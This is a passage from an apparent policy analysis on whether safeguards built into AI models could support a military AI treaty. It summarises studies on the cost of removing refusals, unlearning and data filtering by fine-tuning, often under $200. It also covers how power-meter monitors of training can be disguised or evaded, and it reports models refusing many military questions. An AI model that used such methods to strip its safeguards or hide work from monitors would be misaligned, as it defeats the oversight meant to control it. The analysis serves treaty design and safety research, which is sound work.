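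The researchers then modified one of the company's own military models to suppress its refusals. Its answer rate rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. But DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 per cent of the questions without modification, so an army could have gained nearly as much by choosing a different model as by removing the refusals.

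These rates overstate how often soldiers would be refused an answer, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models serve soldiers badly. The modified model still refused 29 per cent of the questions, so FitzGerald and colleagues argue that eliminating refusals would require deeper specialisation.

The study also offers treaty drafters little evidence about data filtering. On the veterans' questions, no model claimed not to know the answer more than 0.8 per cent of the time. The models were mostly refusing to answer, and suppressing refusals can't supply knowledge that a developer left out of the training data.

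A fairly small team can also add knowledge to a model, at least when the knowledge is public. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems. The team began with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model with about eight billion weights, and trained it further using 8,119 openly available American defence publications and ten years of official defence news. Park and colleagues report that the model achieved strong results on defence questions and that its general abilities remained competitive.

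After cleaning, the publications contained about 107 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training on them once takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight H100 chips could do that in roughly half an hour, although the team's later training stages required more computation. A government therefore doesn't need a leading model or a large data centre for general military work.

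The evidence is much weaker for weapons design. The Korean project trained a model on publicly available US military doctrine, procedures and terminology. An agreement on specific weapons would probably not restrict that material, and the documents it did restrict would be much harder to collect.

### Using the protected model as it is

For many purposes a government doesn't have to convert anything. Dodge and Hochberg write that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude largely drafted that part of their paper.) A supply officer can ask a commercial model to plan truck routes without changing its weights.

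The best example for this view is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign. The group attacked about thirty targets in government, finance, technology and chemical manufacturing, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. It used a commercial product that anyone could subscribe to, so it needed neither the model's weights nor any fine-tuning. Anthropic did at least find out, which would have been much less likely if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

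Developers also permit a good deal of military work. According to the California court, the terms that covered the Pentagon's use of Claude in January 2026 already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. No conversion barrier would affect those uses, because they require no conversion, so K is zero.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government's remaining route is to order a domestic developer to supply what it wants. The best-documented example is American and began with contract terms. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

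The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model, so the dispute does not test a conversion barrier. It does show how a government behaves when a developer's restrictions get in its way.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in domestic surveillance.

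On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from defence work. Hegseth said the department might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

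Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

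The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

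The dispute only partly supports the sceptics. The government threatened to compel Anthropic but never did, and Anthropic kept its two prohibitions. But the department could use other vendors. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised such concerns. xAI had already agreed to "all lawful uses" of its model Grok in classified systems, and OpenAI signed a contract for all lawful purposes while keeping its own safeguards. One developer's refusal does little to raise K if its competitors will supply a similar model.

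Switching suppliers still took time, even for the richest armed forces in the world. According to the Clearinghouse, Anthropic complained that the department had banned contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic offered to do so at nominal cost throughout the transition. But an order to a cooperative developer would avoid that delay, and developers do cooperate. When Claude's commercial version refused some requests from the US public health agency in 2025, Anthropic promptly worked with the agency to fix the problem.

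A treaty would therefore have to bind governments as well as companies, by forbidding them to order or buy a version without the barrier. Other governments might learn of a breach from court records. The California judge, for example, quoted emails between Amodei and a senior defence official that would otherwise have stayed private. In a country where a company can't safely sue the government, there would be no such record.

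Dodge and Hochberg make this imbalance one of their main objections to any AI agreement. They argue that American companies would comply because American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese government would make sure Chinese companies did not. They treat Chinese cheating as a certainty, which they can't establish for a treaty that doesn't exist, but the difference in openness is real. If only American developers built barriers into their models, the agreement would slow everyone except the Chinese government, which it was meant to restrain.

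### Limits on weapons and uses

If governments have so many ways around a barrier in a model, an agreement could leave models alone and limit the weapons that use them. Hickey prefers this approach, with the INF Treaty as the example. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors could count the missiles, read their serial numbers and watch the host destroy them. Governments could similarly agree on which missiles, drones or other weapons they may connect to a foundation model. They could also tighten existing weapons limits to account for what AI adds.

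The approach avoids the problem that governments can take the cheapest route to a model, because they still have to build the drone whether they train their own model, download one or order one. States would also keep the economic benefits of general models.

Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon runs, since its owner can easily change the software. A pilot might fly a drone during an inspection and a model might fly it the next day. A verifiable limit would therefore have to apply to physical features, such as the number of drones or whether they can carry munitions, and would restrict remotely piloted weapons as well as autonomous ones. Governments that refused such limits before AI have little reason to accept them now.

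Much military AI also has no distinctive weapon attached. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers have concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance and target selection, which already endanger civilians. The US rules of the time required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Almost no existing model crossed the general threshold, so the rules did not cover military uses of smaller models.

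Some of their evidence is proposals and advertising, such as a defence contractor's offer to generate targeting reports automatically from public sources. They also acknowledge that the Israeli systems they cite from the war in Gaza, including Lavender, were not foundation models. The Pentagon's terms for Claude are stronger evidence because they permitted intelligence analysis with a leading commercial model.

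Unlike the other sceptics, Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that developers should remove personal information from training data, because they think commercial models trained on it help surveillance. They also suggest separating military AI from commercial models altogether. Removing personal information would itself be a conversion barrier, built by the same method as a filter for nerve agents. It would be much harder to build, because nearly everything developers collect from the internet contains personal details. It would do least against governments with large surveillance files of their own.

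An agreement could instead forbid particular uses, whatever the model or weapon. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that a major operation should not begin without human involvement, is a limit of this kind. It covers every route because it applies wherever the model came from. But other governments would have to observe decisions inside a command post, which is harder than observing a data centre.

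### Which governments a barrier could slow

The sceptics' argument is strongest for the governments with the most computing power. The table extends the earlier estimates of conversion time to three hypothetical governments and three sizes of barrier, ranging from roughly what current safeguards achieve to the computing used to train a leading 2024 model.

| Chips available | 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
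|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About a second | Under an hour | 3.5 days |
| 1,000 | About a minute | 3.5 days | About 350 days |
| 8 | 2.5 hours | More than 14 months | About 120 years |

Engineers can't really divide a small job among 100,000 chips, so the shortest times are only a guide to scale.

A government with frontier computing, such as the US or China, can use all four routes, and even the largest barrier in the table would delay it by less than a week. If the treaty required the barrier, breaking it could still help prove intent. But the government could instead train a new model without a barrier, leaving no broken one behind. Accusers would then have to show that the new model existed and that the treaty covered it.

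By contrast, a government with modest computing, such as 1,000 chips, would need nearly ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so it can't realistically build its own leading model. A barrier of 10^25 FLOP would delay it by most of a year. It might rent computing abroad to save time. Dodge and Hochberg cite a review of more than fifty Chinese public tenders, in which at least eleven organisations sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A barrier could therefore give real warning of such governments' efforts, as long as cloud companies check what their customers are running.

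Dodge and Hochberg want the US to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment instead of negotiating. Like most limits on hardware, this would lengthen the delay that a barrier causes, but only temporarily. They cite estimates that the American advantage in these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years.

Governments that rely on downloaded models would face the longest delays if they had to break the barrier themselves, but they are also the most likely to avoid it by downloading something else. Every capable model already published without a filter remains available, and these governments could all use a single converted copy of a protected model. A barrier in a new model therefore withholds only the capability that model has beyond the best unprotected one. DeepSeek R1 and its successors may already be good enough for logistics or intelligence work, but the difference could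 be large for weapons design if new models become much more capable than those already available.

Barriers are therefore better suited to an agreement that keeps dangerous abilities from spreading than to one that restrains the leading powers. Pilat similarly concluded that technical barriers in nuclear technology do least against the most advanced states. The US and China could slow other countries by putting the same barrier into every capable open-weight model their companies release, but they would need other means of checking each other.

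## What it costs to undo today's safeguards

The sceptics' argument depends partly on a government being able to undo a built-in safeguard for a trivial sum. Several groups of researchers have measured what it costs to undo current safeguards by fine-tuning protected models until the lost ability returned. In the experiments described here, the computing for a successful attack never cost much more than $200, and in most it cost far less.

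The results come in several units. One is the training step, a single adjustment of a model's weights after it has processed a batch of examples. Steps are hard to compare across models because a step on a large model can take thousands of times more computing than a step on a small one. The amount of computing is a better measure, and the figures below for language models use the earlier estimate of six operations per weight per token.

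Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate the cost of computing by assuming that an H100 chip runs at 34 per cent of its peak speed and rents for $4 an hour. An exaFLOP, or 10^18 operations, then costs about $3.30. Where a study gives no price, the figures below use the same rate.

### Refusals, unlearning and the TAR method

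Trained refusals are the cheapest safeguard to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports other early results, including that one team needed roughly a hundred examples, and that another spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

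These attacks are cheap because fine-tuning only has to change how the model responds, which takes few examples. Unlearning has proved less durable than researchers hoped. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model a science, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

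In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks so that real attacks undo less of its safeguards. On a model with eight billion weights, it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps, whereas ordinary refusal training fails within a few. Developers of such defences have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that independent testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps for any method added after pretraining.

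In the broadest independent comparison, Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models, trying 40 training settings per attack. Every model, including five that other researchers had hardened, ended with a worst-case score above 0.74 out of 1 without losing more than 10 per cent of its general ability. TAR helped somewhat, lowering the worst-case score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.12, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the hardened model scored about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the original, and few companies would sell a model that had lost that much.

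They also rebuilt seven published defences, including TAR, and applied them to three models. None withstood a full-strength attack without serious damage to the model. In one case, careful tuning made a defence protect better against the deliberately weak attack, cutting the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. These safeguards may therefore stop a careless user, but probably not somebody who is trying to remove them.

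Larger models were no better protected. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version under the same type of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that attackers can also bypass some safeguards without retraining, so fine-tuning is not always the cheapest way to undo them.

### Filtering a language model's training data

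The largest improvement came from building the safeguard into pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the open-source group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, a program searched the text for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the main collection. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some.

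The filtered models did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and about as well as before on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned them twice through a set of 24,453 scientific papers from the same field, which amounted to 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added later.

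Fine-tuning the models on encyclopaedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model for harmless work, did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The safeguards added after pretraining, however, quickly stopped working. This is direct evidence that a careless contractor would not restore a model's knowledge of a filtered subject by accident.

The attack with the scientific papers took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Estimates of its price range from about $50 to $200, mainly because they count different numbers of runs. The researchers' four attack runs took about 17 hours in total on two H200 chips, a newer relative of the H100. Those 34 chip-hours would cost $170 at $5 an hour, or $200 at a slightly higher rent. Maiwald and colleagues put a single run that retrains all the weights at close to ten chip-hours, or $50. A violator who already knew which settings would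 work could pay the lower sum, but one who had to experiment would pay the higher sum or more.

Neither figure is exactly the amount of fine-tuning needed to break the filter. *Deep Ignorance* reports how much fine-tuning its models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues read the same result as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. The difference hardly matters for a government. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", since anyone equipped for a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

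The most elaborate version of the filter took 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP to build and apply, about twenty times as much as the attack. It still added less than 1 per cent to the compute needed to train the model, so a developer could easily accommodate it.

### The 7,000-fold figure

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages from which they had removed medical material. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical tokens.

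The largest model trained with token filtering took about 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. With whole-document filtering, the factor was about 30.

The 7,000 figure applies only to somebody who has no medical documents. A government that wants to undo the filter would collect the missing documents and fine-tune the finished model on them, which is much quicker. Rathi and Radford measured this separately and found that, for their largest model, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Those are useful gains, but a negotiator who relied on the 7,000 figure would greatly overestimate how hard it is to cheat.

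The large number still suggests how much trouble a violator would have if it could not get the documents at all, so restricting access to specialist data could help a treaty more than the filter alone.

### Protein models at five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, provide the fullest measurements of how the recovery cost changes with model size. They studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from sequences of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The models matter for safety because developers usually release the weights and others can easily modify models this small.

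The team trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights on a public database of about 50 million protein sequences. At each size they trained one model on the full database and others on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, a little under 5 per cent of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1 per cent.

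Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened with size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered versions gained only 36 per cent of the unfiltered models' improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99 per cent of the improvement for other proteins. A developer could therefore filter a large model with little effect on customers who don't work on viral proteins.

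To measure how long the barrier lasts, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 435,000 of the viral sequences they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Because they checked the models only at intervals, the results are ranges.

The two smallest models had recovered their ability to predict missing parts of a protein sequence by the first check, after less than 0.04 exaFLOP. The 150-million-parameter model needed 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP, the 650-million-parameter model 4.1 to 4.6 and the 3-billion-parameter model 14 to 24. For the largest model, that is 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, or $47 to $79. The ability to predict the effects of mutations came back sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOP in the largest model.

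The fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins. At 650 million weights, this loss was less than a tenth of the gap that the fine-tuning had closed, so it would hardly discourage a violator.

Recovery of a filtered ability does not necessarily prove intent, because an innocent project could restore part of it without using any of the removed data. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins also rose, closing 63 per cent of its original gap. The model still lagged behind an unfiltered one given the same training, so inspectors would need to compare the two before drawing conclusions.

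The table lists the measured costs. The studies report the FLOP ranges for the protein models and the prices for removing refusals and for the largest protein model. Most of the other prices, the FLOP figures for language models and the protein step counts were calculated from the studies' numbers.

| Safeguard | Model size (weights) | Fine-tuning | FLOP | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
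| Refusals, OpenAI chat model | Not published | 10 examples | Not reported | Under $0.20 |
| Refusals, Llama 2 chat | 70 billion | Not reported | Not reported | Under $200 |
| TAR | 8 billion | Hundreds of steps | Not reported | Not reported |
| Filtering, dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | Up to 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^19 | $50 to $200 |
| Filtering, medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 6 × 10^14 | Under 1 cent |
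| Filtering plus suppression, medicine | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^16 | About 4 cents |
| Filtering, viral proteins | 8 and 35 million | Up to 500 steps | Under 4 × 10^16 | Under 15 cents |
| Filtering, viral proteins | 150 million | 1,000 to 1,500 steps | 2.9 to 4.4 × 10^17 | $1 to $1.50 |
| Filtering, viral proteins | 650 million | 3,500 to 4,000 steps | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 | $14 to $15 |
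| Filtering, viral proteins | 3 billion | 3,000 to 5,000 steps | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 | $47 to $79 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each study used its own test of recovery. A small model can match an unfiltered model's ability to predict medical text much more easily than a larger model can answer hard biology questions.

### What happens as models grow

The models that governments would want to convert are hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments, so anyone hoping to build a serious barrier needs to know how the cost of recovery changes with model size. The studies disagree. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models need less fine-tuning to recover from filtering, measured as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse for protein models and note the conflict. They had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The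 larger models did improve faster at each step, but filtering had also set them further back, and this outweighed the faster improvement.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the teams compared recovery with pretraining budgets that scaled differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, as developers normally do, while every protein model received the same 315 billion tokens. When pretraining grows with the model, the cost of recovery can rise in dollars but shrink as a share of the pretraining cost.

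*DETER* tested document filtering in medical experiments on language models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. As the models grew, the number of tokens needed to undo the filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, and fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining. But each token takes more computing on a larger model, so the total computing needed rose about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, which was nine times as large.

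The protein results also appear to rise less steeply with model size when measured in tokens. A model with 3 billion weights uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as one with 650 million, which is enough to explain the rise between these two largest models, and their ranges for the number of steps overlap. So at the upper end of both studies, the computing needed to undo a filter seems to grow roughly in proportion to model size, although it grew faster between 150 million and 650 million weights.

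Suppression during pretraining is the most promising exception. The developer first filters the data, then at regular intervals uses some of the removed documents to train the model away from the subject. In *DETER*, undoing this took more than five times as many tokens for the largest model as for the smallest, and nearly fifty times as much computing. For the largest model, undoing suppression took 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone. Models with suppression kept their general abilities about as well as models with other safeguards, but lost some skill in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

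Four cents is still a very low price, and it reflects the small model and the easy test more than the method. The growth with model size is encouraging, but *DETER* is a single study of four sizes, and it used a gentler setting for the largest. Nobody has shown that the trend continues for another three orders of magnitude.

A rough extrapolation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that the cost of undoing a filter follows

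cost = C × (N/N₀)^k

where C is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights, N is the size of the new model and k describes how fast the cost grows. Take the 3-billion protein model as the starting point, with C at $79, and imagine a model with a trillion weights. If the cost grows in proportion to size (k = 1), undoing the filter would cost about $26,000. If it grows as fast as it did between the 150-million and 650-million models (k = 1.7), it would cost about $1.5 million. A defence ministry could afford either. The calculation stretches the data by a factor of more than 300 and applies a result from proteins to other kinds of model, so it is only a guide to the range of possibilities.

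### The ceiling, and how fast it falls

However good the methods become, the cost of training a comparable model from scratch limits how expensive they can make conversion. Pretraining each model for *Deep Ignorance* took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $100,000 at the rate used here. For a leading 2024 model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be about $33 million.

Undoing today's safeguards takes far less training than pretraining does. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the tokens used in pretraining. The share was at most 0.4 per cent for the largest protein model and about 0.01 per cent for suppression in the largest medical model. In principle, barriers could be hundreds or thousands of times stronger.

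In practice the limit is probably well below the cost of a new model. A protected model already has the language, arithmetic, history and other knowledge that pretraining provides, so a violator only has to add the missing subject. That should take a small part of the original effort unless the developer finds a way to make the model bad at learning it, which TAR and suppression both try to do. Other researchers propose encrypting the weights so that a model runs, or accepts changes, only after an authorised decryption step, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that no one has demonstrated such schemes on the largest models.

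The ceiling, which is the cost of training a model anew, is also falling. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that each year the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4, and better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three. Together these would cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The table applies the slowest of these rates (1.4) and the fastest (4.2) to the cost of training each model anew.

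| | Today | After three years, at 1.4 times a year | After three years, at 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in *Deep Ignorance* | $100,000 | $38,000 | $1,400 |
| Leading model of 2024 | $33 million | $12 million | $450,000 |

If costs fall at the fast rate, training the smaller model from scratch would cost about $80 after five years, roughly what it costs today to undo the filter on the largest protein model. Even a perfect barrier in the smaller model would then provide almost no protection.

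The fast rate is much less certain than the slow one. Training methods improve in jumps, and a method that makes pretraining more efficient may not help equally with fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The hardware rate is a safer minimum, and it is still a problem for a treaty that is meant to last. To find how strong a barrier must be today if it is to keep its value, multiply the price that should remain by the yearly factor, once for each year:

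price needed today = price wanted later × r^t

Here r is the yearly factor and t is the number of years. For a barrier to still cost $1 million to undo after three years, it must cost $2.7 million to undo now at the slow rate, or $74 million at the fast rate. Since $74 million is more than twice the ceiling for a leading 2024 model, no barrier in such a model could cost that much to undo.

Developers keep training larger models, and each new generation starts with a higher ceiling on conversion costs. This protects the newest abilities for a while, but not those that an older or smaller model can provide well enough. For those, a barrier's value falls every year after the model's release, and the developer can't add a stronger barrier to copies that people have already downloaded.

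### The skill to do it

Removing safeguards takes skill and motivation as well as money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to do it, and is more concerned about highly motivated attackers. Maiwald and colleagues note that some groups may not yet be able to fine-tune a large language model. They would need someone who could prepare the data, set up the training, notice when it was going wrong and judge the result.

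AI agents now do much of this engineering. They write and run training code, look for faults and try again, and can work for many hours without supervision. Maiwald and colleagues used language models to write and debug the code for their study. A government with only a few trained engineers can therefore attempt a conversion that would have needed a specialist team three years ago.

This change matters little to the US or China, which have plenty of engineers, but more to the countries and armed groups that barriers were most likely to slow. It also weakens one of the more promising signs for intelligence services to watch, the recruitment of machine-learning engineers to work alongside weapons scientists. The weapons scientists themselves are harder to replace, because somebody still has to know whether the model's advice is correct.

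### The data that every experiment took for granted

In all these experiments the researchers already had the material that the filter had removed. A real violator may not, and collecting it could cost far more than the computing. The fine-tuning data for *Deep Ignorance* came from a research collection called WMDP. Its creators spent over $200,000, but that paid for tests and datasets in several fields, so the biology documents alone cost less. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a good dataset might take tens of thousands of dollars and a great deal of expert time, hundreds of times the price of the computing. The WMDP documents are fairly harmless by design, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

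*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether obtaining the data is a real bottleneck. The answer also depends on the subject. Most protein sequences are in public databases, so for protein models Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably leave the cost of finding data out of their calculation. Governments keep records of weapons tests secret, so this obstacle, like the others, most hinders states without a weapons programme of their own.

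The protein results give some support to controls on data. When the researchers removed only certain families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families, which suggests that they had not learned about the missing families from the remaining data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may need to control access to the data or the models as well as filter the data.

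Other weaknesses in the evidence push the estimates in different directions. Apart from a few tests on models with 32 billion or 70 billion weights, nearly all the measurements come from models with eight billion or fewer, so they probably understate the costs for a leading system. But the researchers may have missed cheaper attacks, and a determined government would keep looking. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of fine-tuning and trained each model once, so chance could account for some of the difference between model sizes.

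*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues that much of the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the test models were set up rather than from filtering. If that is right, undoing the filter costs less than even the lower estimate of $50.

All the tests also measure substitutes for the ability that matters for a treaty. A model that answers multiple-choice questions about biology, or predicts the next word of a medical paper, has recovered a test score, which doesn't show that it can give reliable help with a weapon. Nobody has measured what it costs to give a filtered model that ability, which would take further training, expert checking and perhaps laboratory work. That cost is certainly higher than the figures in the table, but barriers built into the model would account for only part of it.

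Developers could improve the evidence by running these tests on their own models before release, but few do. As of March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The paper also cites a finding that one version of data filtering was ineffective on that model.

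## Whether monitors could see a conversion of that size

A job that costs $200 or less in computing leaves very little for an outsider to find. Eight H100 chips could repeat the attack in *Deep Ignorance* in about 80 minutes. To make a violation detectable, a barrier has to make the work large enough for monitors to distinguish from everything else data centres do, and how large that is depends on the monitors' tools.

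### Tools in use and tools on paper

No AI agreement has a verification system yet. Four days after Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which explores the possibilities and limits of a system between the two countries. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods that such a system could combine. Governments could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite images, insiders, electricity data, customs records and financial records. Three depend on access to data centres, chip factories and AI companies, and two on chips that report their own location or use.

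In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The middle column of the table follows those ratings.

| Method | Readiness | What it would miss in a conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Possible now | Work done between visits |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Already exist | Chips that a government owns |
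| Electricity use of a whole site | Possible now, as a rough measure | Small jobs among larger ones |
| Registry of chips | Needs engineering but no new science | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Location checks that time a chip's replies to known servers | Needs engineering | What the chip is computing |
| Counters inside the chip | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Older chips |
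| Saved snapshots of a training run that inspectors can replay | Needs research | Runs that nobody recorded |

Most of even the simpler tools have not yet been adopted. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the timing check as not at all invasive, but lists it among methods that export-control officials do not yet use. The EU's compute rules, and the US rules repealed in 2025, relied on developers' own figures. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think inspectors with enough physical access could replace much of the missing technology.

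Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use depend on the share of all chips they cover. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent in specific buildings. Much of the rest is probably traceable, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

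The size of a site largely determines whether anyone can find it from outside. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. One satellite-image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container and draws about 100 kilowatts, as millions of ordinary businesses do. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

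### What a power meter would show

A government that wanted to convert a model could also use a known data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provides the best evidence on monitoring such sites. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute at full power, then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The cycle is visible in the whole building's electricity supply. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96 per cent or more of undisguised training runs, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of sites that were only answering users' requests.

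These results are for a training run that uses nine-tenths of the site's computing power. Kimpson and colleagues filled the remaining tenth with four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, and included the same mixture in the innocent sites. Their method therefore treats small fine-tuning jobs as normal background, and a conversion would be one of those jobs. A site that did nothing but fine-tune would probably show a distinctive rhythm, but monitors would need a meter there to detect it.

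Operators can disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found escaped detection in 56 per cent of runs during the first hour and in 13 per cent over a full day. In a small experiment, it also required 93 per cent more computing to train the model equally well. That would be expensive for a run costing millions of dollars, but it would add less than $200 to the cost of undoing one of today's filters. A short job may also end before the meter has enough evidence.

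Monitors could measure the power draw of individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single H200 and told training apart from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. When they disguised training as ordinary use in four different ways, a detector prepared for such disguises still caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of them. With a probe on every chip, monitors could probably notice even a small training job. But companies train models every day, and the probes would not show what a model was learning.

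Scher and Thiergart describe a different approach, in which a data centre accounts for its chip-hours and shows that the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation. This could work well for a large training run. A site with 10,000 chips has about 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and a job of 10^23 FLOP would use about 84,000 of them, or 1.2 per cent. Undoing a filter on a model with a trillion weights might take only about 1,500 chip-hours, or 0.02 per cent, and no operator is likely to keep records that exact.

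### The limits in the draft treaty

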